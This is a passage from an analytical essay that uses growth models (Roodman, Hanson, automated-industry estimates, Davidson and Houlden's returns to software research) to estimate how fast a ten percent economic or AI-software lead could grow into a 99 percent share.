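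Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either side of 2047 for the date at which world output reaches infinity. It puts the chance that this never happens at about 1 in 10^69. Both figures assume that the equation is correct, but Roodman shows that it misses important features of the historical record.

To test the model, he refitted it for each date using only earlier data, simulated many paths forward and checked where the actual figure fell among them. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no pattern from one date to the next. But output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. So a single exponent fitted to the past underpredicts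 the Industrial Revolution and overpredicts recent growth.

### Does 2047 fit the growth rate we actually have?

The formula for an owner's time left, 1/(ε × growth rate), also applies to the world. If the world had 28 years left in 2019 and ε is 0.552, output must have been growing 6.5 percent a year. Roodman's fitted values imply slightly faster growth, 7.1 percent, because random shocks in his equation delay the median date by about three years. Actual growth was 2.9 percent between 2018 and 2019 and averaged about 3.5 percent over the 2010s (own arithmetic from his data). The fitted curve therefore puts growth at about twice the actual rate.

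On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, output in 2026 would be 68 percent above its 2019 level, compared with 23 percent if it grew at 3 percent a year.

For two isolated owners with ε = 0.552, a ten percent lead becomes a 99 percent share in 28 years if growth starts at 6.5 percent, and in 60 years if it starts at 3 percent (own arithmetic).

For an economy like today's, 60 years is the better figure, because the formula needs the growth rate on the starting day, which statisticians measure directly. The 6.5 percent rate comes from fitting one curve to 12,000 years of data, and that curve overshoots the present. As the table shows, using the measured rate also narrows the disagreement between the four versions, which then give between 53 and 77 years.

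Even the 60-year figure assumes that the long-run exponent applies from now on, starting from today's growth rate. Recent decades don't support that assumption. World output growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.5 percent in the 2010s, while the economy became roughly six times as large. Those decades alone give an ε of about −0.2 (own arithmetic). An economy that AI had already transformed would probably start from a much higher growth rate, so D would have to come from estimates of that economy.

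### Weak ancient data and the slowdown

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history before the twentieth century. In the discussion below the post, he said that ten thousand years of economic history looked too complex and varied to be modeled with one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters. He considered several alternatives, including that each era might have had its own steady growth rate, or that growth might have surged after a breakthrough and then faded. Of the non-hyperbolic possibilities, he thought it most likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed under a rough upper limit.

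The ancient data are weak. Roodman's paper gives error ranges of 100 percent either way for population in 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Income estimates are worse. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no figures and assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

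He checked whether such errors matter by lowering all the figures according to their uncertainty, the oldest by the most, and then raising them the same way. The exponent moved only to 0.49 and 0.62, respectively, and the median year to 2050 and 2043. But because these checks shift all the early figures in the same direction, they can't show whether growth sped up gradually before the Industrial Revolution or was steady and then jumped. Garfinkel argues that the data aren't good enough to tell, and one participant in the discussion who defended the hyperbolic reading provisionally agreed.

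Replacing the output series with one by the economist Brad De Long also lowers the exponent, from 0.60 to 0.52 with both series ending in 2000. The median projected year of infinite output moves from 2031 to 2022.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value eventually leads to infinity. That is a good answer to whether history points towards a singularity. But time to dominance depends heavily on the size of B. A ten percent lead takes nearly twice as long to become a 99 percent share at B = 0.55 as at B = 1, and ten times as long at B = 0.1. Garfinkel's argument against B = 1 therefore matters for time to dominance even if Roodman is right that B is positive.

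Roodman also asked for an explicit statistical model. Without one, he argued, people can say that a curve fits history "more or less well" but cannot be proved wrong. On the central issue, he conceded that growth may speed up in separate episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

Growth has probably slowed since the 1960s because extra output no longer produces extra people, as Kremer's feedback loop requires. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, and population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1 percent in 1968. Richer societies now tend to have fewer children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for growth to accelerate again. Machines that can do research would restore the loop, because output can be used to build more of them.

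Holden Karnofsky's best guess in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is that accelerating growth fits the past reasonably well, though the evidence is ambiguous. His view seems about right for the sign of ε, but the value of 0.55 is much less certain because it depends on assuming the exponent stayed constant across hunting, farming and industry.

### Hanson's alternative: a few steady growth rates

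Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same history as three periods of steady growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode starts as a small part of the economy, grows at its own constant rate and eventually takes over. Farming displaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry has mixed with farming and taken over slowly.

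His model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His model has somewhat of an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one participant argued that a theory with more adjustable numbers should start with a lower probability. Another replied that what we know about similar systems, such as industries that grow in bursts and then level off, easily outweighs the extra complexity.

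Hanson's model also overpredicts recent growth. The industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part in 2020 in the model, so world growth that year should be halfway between their growth rates, or about 5.5 percent (own arithmetic). The actual rate was about 3 percent. The slowdown is therefore a problem for both readings of history.

If Hanson is right, ε is zero between jumps, and shares change only when one owner enters the next growth mode before the others. The leader reaches a 99 percent share if it doubles about 6.6 times before its rival follows. That takes a head start of about 6,000 years at farming's growth rate and 42 years at industry's, where output doubles every 6.3 years. Assuming that the next jump resembles earlier ones, Hanson estimates that output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode. A head start of 9 to 15 weeks would then be enough for a 99 percent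 share (own arithmetic).

His estimates of when this might happen are far less precise, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the model and on which earlier period he uses as a guide.

Size could still matter a little by affecting who discovers a new mode first. Hanson mentions a version in which the number of attempts to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. If two isolated owners each made attempts in proportion to their size, and one was ten percent larger, the larger one would discover the mode first 52 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

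Roodman points out that Hanson's reading doesn't rule out runaway growth. If each growth mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, the next one could be followed by another within days.

### Why the world's exponent need not hold for one owner

All these estimates are for the world as a whole, but time to dominance depends on how a single owner's growth responds to its own size. The exponent for the world can be very different from the exponent for one owner, because in Kremer's explanation growth speeds up as people share ideas.

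Roodman illustrates this with a simple economy. Doubling its workers, machines and skills doubles its output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling its technology as well doubles output again. Whoever owns the machines keeps the first doubling, but the second comes from ideas, which anyone who learns of them can use. If two owners share all their ideas and reinvest at the same rate, both grow faster as the world economy grows, but a ten percent lead stays at ten percent, even though world output could follow Roodman's curve towards infinity. The faster rivals copy an owner's ideas, the less of the exponent that owner can keep to itself.

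Under hyperbolic growth, splitting the world into isolated parts would also slow growth in each part. This doesn't happen under exponential growth, because two halves that each grow at 3 percent add up to a whole that grows at 3 percent. At ε = 0.552, two almost equal blocs with no exchange between them would each grow at 68 percent of the rate they had together, so 3 percent would become about 2 percent. If one bloc had a ten percent lead, it would need about 88 years to reach a 99 percent share, compared with 60 years at 3 percent (own arithmetic). Anyone who applies the world's exponent to an isolated owner should therefore lower the starting growth rate too.

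The world total can also have a positive exponent when no owner gains anything from size. Suppose 99 percent of the economy grows at 1 percent a year and the remaining 1 percent grows at 5 percent. World growth starts at 1.04 percent. After 115 years the two parts are equal, the economy is about six times as large, and world growth is 3 percent. Comparing the growth rate with size at those two dates gives ε = 0.58, almost exactly Roodman's figure (own arithmetic). Yet each part has grown at a constant rate throughout, regardless of its size.

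Apparent jumps in world growth may well occur when a small group that has been outgrowing everyone else becomes a large part of the total, as a participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post suggested. He thought AI might follow the same course, with an automated sector that doubles every year or two and adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. If past jumps happened this way, the history of the world total shows fast growers overtaking slow ones, rather than a leader pulling away because it is large.

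The best test would be to fit the model separately to regions that had little contact with each other. Roodman considered this but concluded that the data don't allow it. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so fitting Eurasia alone changes the results little. For the Americas before European contact, his source has only seven population estimates.

He fitted output per person in France, which he uses as a stand-in for the most advanced economies, and found B = 0.945. This is very weak evidence of a strong scale effect in a single country, because it rests on 21 observations and has a standard error of 0.26. With the fitted values, the median path starting in 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by about 6700 BCE. France was also using ideas from the rest of the world for most of that time.

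## How fast a fully automated economy could double, and whether each doubling would be quicker

If machines do all the work, including building other machines, an economy can turn output directly into more workers. This would restore Kremer's feedback loop, so the economy could grow much faster than any on record. Faster growth would not necessarily widen a small lead, though people often use "explosive growth" to mean both.

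*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, cites Davidson's 2021 threshold for explosive growth, which is an increase in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years. The review also describes scenarios in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, or in which output approaches infinity on a finite date. An economy could pass Davidson's threshold by growing at a steady 35 percent for decades, without its growth rate ever rising. In the formula for time to dominance, the doubling time D would be short but ε would be zero.

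### Machines that build machines, with fixed technology

Let K be all the machines, buildings, robots and computers that a principal owns, and let A be the output that each unit of K produces in a year. The principal reinvests a fraction s of its output, and its capital wears out at a rate δ. Then

growth rate of K = sA − δ

Twice as many robot factories make twice as many robots, so the growth rate doesn't depend on the capital stock, K, and ε is zero. Even if both economies doubled every month, a ten percent lead would stay at ten percent. In a survey of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, but this wouldn't add to the advantage of size.

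Owners who save more still pull ahead of those who save less, and sooner than in a slow economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, from a 2026 series of posts on automated industry, gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at 0.80 a year (doubling every ten months). If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years, and 99 times as much after 11.5 (own arithmetic).

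### Adding research done by machines

If machines also do the research, A rises over time. It rises faster when more machines work on it, and more slowly as the easier ideas run out:

growth rate of A ∝ K^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress, and at λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by 41 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 3, the same research effort yields an eighth as much progress once technology has doubled.

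If wear and tear is small enough to ignore, the growth rate of K is proportional to A. In the long run capital and technology speed up together, so the growth rate of A must also become proportional to A. That gives

K^λ × A^(−β) ∝ A, and so A ∝ K^(λ/(1+β))

Output Y is A × K, which is proportional to K^((1+λ+β)/(1+β)). Rewriting the growth rate in terms of output gives

growth rate ∝ Y^(λ/(1+λ+β)), and so ε = λ/(1+λ+β)

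With λ = 1 and β = 3, ε is 0.2. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. A ten percent lead becomes a 99 percent share after 7.1 times the initial doubling time, by which point the leader's output has doubled 31 times (own arithmetic). That is about a three-billionfold increase, far more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth could power if output rose in proportion to energy use.

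### How much harder do ideas get?

The value of 3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared American research effort with the productivity growth it produced. Effort grew roughly three times as fast as productivity, and productivity growth didn't speed up. If λ is 1, this implies that β is about 3.

The record determines only the ratio of β to λ, so lowering λ to 0.5 means also lowering β to 1.5, which reduces ε from 0.2 to 0.17. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the stronger objection that no constant λ is plausible. Growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. If research can be split into only a limited number of useful pieces, λ falls towards zero as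 the number of AI researchers grows, and ε falls with it. The article still predicts that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

Some of the measured decline in research productivity may come from less able researchers rather than harder-to-find ideas. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average researcher's ability fell by about 48 percent as the profession expanded, which would explain roughly half of the decline. Copies of one AI model don't get less able as their number grows, so the remaining half of the decline seems to suit automated research better. Halving β to 1.5 while keeping λ at 1 raises ε to 0.29. The time to a 99 percent share then drops to 5 times the starting doubling time, and the number of doublings drops to 23 (own arithmetic).

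Another problem with using this record is that Bloom and his co-authors measured productivity in an economy where labour was expensive, whereas ε depends on output per unit of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* calculates how fast the American economy could have reproduced its own capital if labour had been free. That rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with more and better machines. Decades of research thus lowered the quantity that has to rise for ε to be positive. Research in an automated economy would presumably aim to save capital, since labour would be cheap, but nobody has measured how hard that would be.

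The formula also describes only the long run, in which technology grows a quarter as fast as capital (for λ = 1 and β = 3). If capital starts doubling every year, technology would have to improve by about 17 percent a year to maintain that ratio. If technology instead starts at 1 percent, roughly the recent pace in rich countries, capital has to double about four times before technology reaches half the required pace, and until then ε is much closer to zero than to 0.2. Output then reaches infinity after about 9.5 initial doubling times, compared with 7.2 if technology improves at the required pace from the start (own arithmetic). A large population of AI researchers at the moment of automation would shorten this delay.

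### Estimates of the starting doubling time

The most detailed estimates of D use input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes from the 2017 tables that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year without any new technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. The series of technical posts sets out the calculation.

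*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* starts from the materials and equipment that each of 398 industries needs and how fast the equipment wears out. It then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if all output went into making more capital. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in wartime.

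| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy can double. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy can't double that fast because robots need buildings and machinery to work with. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4 percent of output, while construction is 19.5 percent and machinery 17 percent. Raising the cost of robots and the computing needed per worker tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

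This explains much of the gap between estimates in years and estimates in months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the robot population could double within months. That estimate is based on the return from investing in robots and ignores the time needed to build factories. Such a pace is plausible while robots are a small part of the economy and the rest of industry supplies them, but it can't last once steel, buildings and electricity have to double too.

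Better production methods would shorten the doubling time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers only techniques that somebody has already used, and selects those that suit cheap labour and scarce capital. An automated mine needs no offices, payroll department or cabs for drivers. Badly run plants could match the best ones. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year has little need for machines that last thirty years. Some industries would return to the methods of 1947, which used more workers and fewer machines. Together these changes give doubling times of four to eight months. A commenter on the post estimated that making everything about five times smaller as well would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale.

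*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how fast an economy with advanced technology could double from how soon a power system could produce the energy it took to build it. An economy that runs on solar power can't grow faster than its panels can replace that energy. Today's panels take about a year, but most of their mass protects them for decades outdoors. Thin panels built to last one year, with storage and a thousand kilometres of transmission, would take about ten days. Including the factories that make them and supply chain delays, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. This limit accounts only for energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and, according to the post, could well be slower.

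Current factories are far from these rates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, an established product, took about eight years to double. They estimate that if robot production accelerated as production of tanks, aircraft and drones has in wartime, output of established types would double every 10 to 16 months. These figures assume that people run the factories, and they cover one small industry that can draw on all the others, so they are a better guide to the start of a build-out than to D for a whole economy.

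Growth models fitted to the existing economy predict much slower growth. Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions and compared a world where AI remains a tool with one where AI agents can replace workers and researchers. The agent economy grows at 4 to 6 percent a year on average, and by 2045 its output is 3.6 times that of the tool economy. In some runs, though, it ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the tool economy, while in about 2 percent it grows more slowly because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

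The next table shows how long a ten percent lead takes to become a 99 percent share under each estimate, with ε at 0.2 (own calculations). The most recent estimates come first.

| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time D | Time to a 99 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Automated economy with 2017 methods | About 1 year | 7 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* | Energy limit with advanced solar power | 10 days to 1 month | 10 weeks to 7 months |
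| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | Best existing or older methods, no consumption | 4 to 8 months | 2.4 to 4.7 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* | 2017 methods, with delays and consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 9 to 15 years |
| Denain and Rivière | Established robot types after a surge in demand | 10 to 16 months | 6 to 9.5 years |
| Sytsma | Average of simulations to 2045 | 12 to 18 years | 85 to 126 years |
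| Davidson, for Forethought | Physical capital just after human-level AI | About 1 year | 7 years |
| Davidson's 2021 threshold | Definition of explosive growth | 2.6 years | 19 years |

All the times in the last column require 31 doublings. If D is a year, the economy would grow to three billion times its present size in about seven years, which no one in this literature considers physically possible on Earth. The column is best read as the earliest date at which size alone could give the leader a near-total share.

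### Early doublings speed up for another reason

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but relatively few machine tools, so it can't immediately grow at its maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change industry by industry while keeping consumption at its present level. It tracks the output of electricity and other utilities, the slowest of the essential industries to expand. In the fastest scenario, the first doubling of this output takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 years and the third 1.1 years. With half of output saved and a six-month construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3 years.

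Technology is fixed in this model and ε is zero. Growth accelerates because the economy shifts towards machinery, metals and construction, and it stops accelerating once the shift is complete. Estimating ε from the fastest scenario would therefore give misleading values of about 0.8 from the first two doublings and 0.35 from the next pair (own arithmetic). Two countries that automate on the same day with the same mix of industries would go through these stages together, and a ten percent lead would still be ten percent at the end.

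But the mix of industries could change the ranking. A smaller economy with a lot of heavy industry might come out of the transition ahead of a larger one that specialises in services.

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A 99 percent share would take a head start of 6.6 years, because the leader would have to double 6.6 times before the follower starts.

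### Tasks that only people can do

Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate soon because, in their view, production depends on many linked tasks and the least productive ones limit total output. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, a fixed number of people do the other half, and neither half substitutes easily for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Doubling the machines' output raises total output by 33 percent. The next three doublings add 20, 11 and 6 percent, and total output can never exceed twice its starting level (own arithmetic). The growth rate falls as the economy gets larger, so ε is below zero and a lead shrinks.

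Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They find that machine productivity at any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so automation has helped mainly by moving tasks to machines that are improving quickly. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model projects output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

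The research model above can show how large a majority that is. Let machines do a share α of the tasks in both production and research, and let a fixed number of people do the rest. The calculation uses a more forgiving assumption than Jones and Tonetti do, in which each task's share of total cost stays constant (the Cobb–Douglas form). Output is then proportional to A × K^α, and the same steps as before give

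ε = N/(N + 1 + β), where N = α(λ + β) − β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, the results are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Share of tasks done by machines | Scale exponent ε | Time from a 10 percent lead to a 99 percent share, in D | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 7 | 31 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 9 | 37 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 11 | 46 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 30 | 121 |
| 75% | 0 | Never | – |
| 50% | −0.33 | Never (the lead shrinks) | – |

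Growth turns hyperbolic only if machines do more than three quarters of the tasks. With β at 1.5, the threshold is 60 percent. Sytsma's simulations show a similar pattern. When AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the agent economy is growing at least 25 percentage points faster than the tool economy by 2045. Partial automation produces much smaller gains.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth can become explosive with far less automation. In their model, advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in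 other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result depends heavily on software, where progress speeds up further progress much more easily than in the economy as a whole. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The two sides disagree mainly about how fast automation will spread. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, notes that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. It expects at least 30 percent because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Growth of 13 percent means a doubling time of 5.7 years. At that rate, with ε = 0.2, a ten percent lead takes about 40 years to become a 99 percent share, compared with 19 years at 30 percent growth (own arithmetic).

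Binder replies that a few human tasks would slow the machine economy less than people expect. If people still have to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. By then, he argues, AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. He adds that some jobs, such as babysitting, may always go to people, but this wouldn't hold back growth because factories don't need babysitters to build more factories.

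This is a good reply about how large the economy could become, but twentyfold growth adds little to a small lead. It amounts to 4.3 doublings, which at ε = 0.2 turn a 10 percent lead into a 19 percent lead (own arithmetic). Growth would produce dominance only if automation of the last tasks continued through many more doublings. Binder's point about babysitters also means that the answer depends on what one measures, because a country with almost none of the world's machines could keep a visible share of measured world output if human services became expensive enough.

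### Delays, energy and materials

It takes time to turn output into working capital. Denain and Rivière put the time to build a new robot factory at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a simple model to show why such delays matter more as growth speeds up. If capital would grow at a rate a without any delay, and new capital takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

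g = a × e^(−gL)

When the construction delay is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to a. When it is at least as long as the doubling time, a large improvement in technology raises growth only slightly, which lowers ε. With a half-year delay, λ = 1 and β = 3, ε falls from 0.2 to 0.16 in an economy that doubles every year, and to 0.05 in one that doubles every month. With a one-week delay, the economy that doubles every month would have an ε of 0.18 (own arithmetic). So D can be short and ε large only if construction times shrink along with the doubling time.

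Robots working around the clock would cut the delays a good deal, but some steps take a minimum amount of time. Concrete has to set, chip factories have to tune their processes, and solar fields produce power only in daylight.

Energy could push ε below zero for a time. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the world's oil. Running entirely on solar power and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. If the whole fall came while the economy grew fourfold, ε would be about −0.4 over that period (own arithmetic). Mining copper and similar metals would also become two to three times as capital-intensive over the first several doublings, but all metals together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

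Whether depletion narrows a lead depends on who owns the deposits. If two principals buy oil on the same market, they face the same rising price, which delays dominance but doesn't prevent it. If each has to rely on its own reserves, the larger one uses them up sooner and its advantage shrinks.

Better solar technology would remove most of the penalty on growth, but land limits how far growth can go. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that panels covering all of the Earth's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, which is 8.4 doublings from today's 18 terawatts. If output rises in step with energy and ε is 0.2, a leader that grows this much extends its lead over its rival from 10 percent to 35 percent. To reach a 99 percent share within 8.4 doublings, it would have to start about seven times as large as its rival (own arithmetic).

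## Estimated returns to AI research and what they do to a lead in software

A robot economy has to mine materials and build and wire new equipment each time it doubles. A company can improve its AI software using chips it already owns, so copper, land and construction time limit software progress much less. If AI systems do AI research, better software also provides more and better researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the runaway form of this feedback loop a *software intelligence explosion*. It could happen without new hardware, and a developer with slightly better software might then pull away from its rivals.

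Whether that happens depends on r, the returns to software research. If r is 2, software doubles twice each time the total research effort to date doubles.

### From r to a scale exponent

Software improves in many ways at once, so the calculation needs a common unit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count one doubling as any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let S be the level of software and L the research labour that goes into improving it. With computing power fixed, their model has

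growth rate of S ∝ L^p × S^(−β)

The exponent p measures how well parallel effort adds up. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23 percent. As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

With human researchers, L grows as fast as companies hire. The growth rate of software S then settles where the added researchers just make up for the problems getting harder, so p times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of S. Software therefore grows r = p/β times as fast as research effort.

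When AI does all the research, better software means more researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(p − β). Replacing β with p/r gives the scale exponent for software:

ε = p × (1 − 1/r)

Davidson and Houlden's median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, give ε = 0.05. A doubling of software doubles the research labour, which speeds up progress by 23 percent, but the remaining problems are harder, which slows it by 16 percent. Together, these effects make progress 3.5 percent faster (own arithmetic).

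If r is below 1, ε is negative and a lead in software shrinks. For research across the whole economy, r is about a third, because effort has grown about three times as fast as productivity.

A very high r can't raise ε above p. If improvements never got harder to find, r would be infinite and ε would equal p. Davidson and Houlden estimate that p is 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. They get 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, which accounts for parallel researchers getting in each other's way, by 0.5, the share of software progress they attribute to labour rather than to computing power for experiments. Once r is well above 1, the uncertainty about p matters more than the uncertainty about r.

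### How the estimate of r goes from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, the field with the best data. Epoch AI estimated that each time the number of computer vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure five times. The third column is this report's own calculation, with p set to 0.3.

| Step | r | ε | What the step rests on |
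|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 0.09 | Data on efficiency and researcher numbers |
| Efficiency gains also buy better capabilities | 2.8 | 0.19 | Small experiments and productivity studies, weighed by judgement |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 0.23 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 0.20 | Judgement |
| Researchers get no larger machines to explore | 1.7 | 0.12 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
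| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 | 0.05 | An assumption about how r falls |

The first adjustment doubles r. A company that makes training twice as efficient can train a more capable model for the same cost, which is worth more than having twice as many copies of the old one. Experiments with small models suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

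They then multiply by 1.45 to account for techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which the computer vision figure leaves out. They give no measurement for this step or for the later cut from 4 to 3. They make the cut because past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year, and researchers in a software-only explosion wouldn't.

The estimate is cut from 3 to 1.7 because some past progress may have come from finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which can't happen if the hardware stays the same. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16.

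The last adjustment assumes that r falls in a straight line to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which they estimate are about ten tenfold improvements away. Since r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expect about three by 2030, which would bring r down to 1.2. If full automation came after only two, r would be about 1.4 and ε about 0.08 (own arithmetic).

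Using only the computer vision figure and the ratio of doubling times would give r = 0.8, and a lead would shrink. Keeping the two upward adjustments and dropping all the downward ones would give r = 4. Whether a lead in software is estimated to grow therefore depends on judgement about which evidence and adjustments to include. As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from the cost of running models, without counting better capabilities, and got a value between 1 and 2.

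They assume r is log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts the chance that r is above 1 at about 58 percent. If p varies independently over its own range, about 36 percent of the combinations give an ε above 0.1 and about 8 percent give one above 0.25 (own arithmetic).

### Other estimates, including two from 2026

Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress with growth in the number of researchers across several areas of machine learning. Their evidence includes OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1.

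*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer data and measures the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, which includes both staff and computing power. Each year, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If staff grows 2.5-fold and the two inputs matter equally, research input grows about 2.9-fold a year.

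Measuring efficiency is the hard part. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, 1.5-fold a year gives r = 0.4, threefold gives 1.0, 3.5-fold gives 1.2 and tenfold gives 2.2 (own arithmetic). The new data leave r almost as uncertain as in 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues also use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise has made research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents came into use. The feedback is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, though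 they find that it has been getting stronger. This is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes research after full automation.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, AI research can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be very fast even when research is below the threshold. The pace of progress alone is therefore not enough to tell whether r is above 1.

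### What r does to a ten percent lead

Calculating the time to dominance also requires a starting doubling time, D. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, and to three months to count better capabilities. They then estimate how much faster software would improve if 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher.

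Davidson and Houlden cite five AI researchers who expected, on average, that such a change would make overall progress 5 times as fast, which implies software progress about 10 times as fast. Other methods gave factors of 15, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements. Three months divided by 8 gives a D of about 11 days.

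The table uses that D and keeps r constant (own arithmetic).

| r | p | ε | Doublings needed to turn a 10 percent lead into 99 to 1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.45 | Never (the lead shrinks) | – |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 115 | 11 months |
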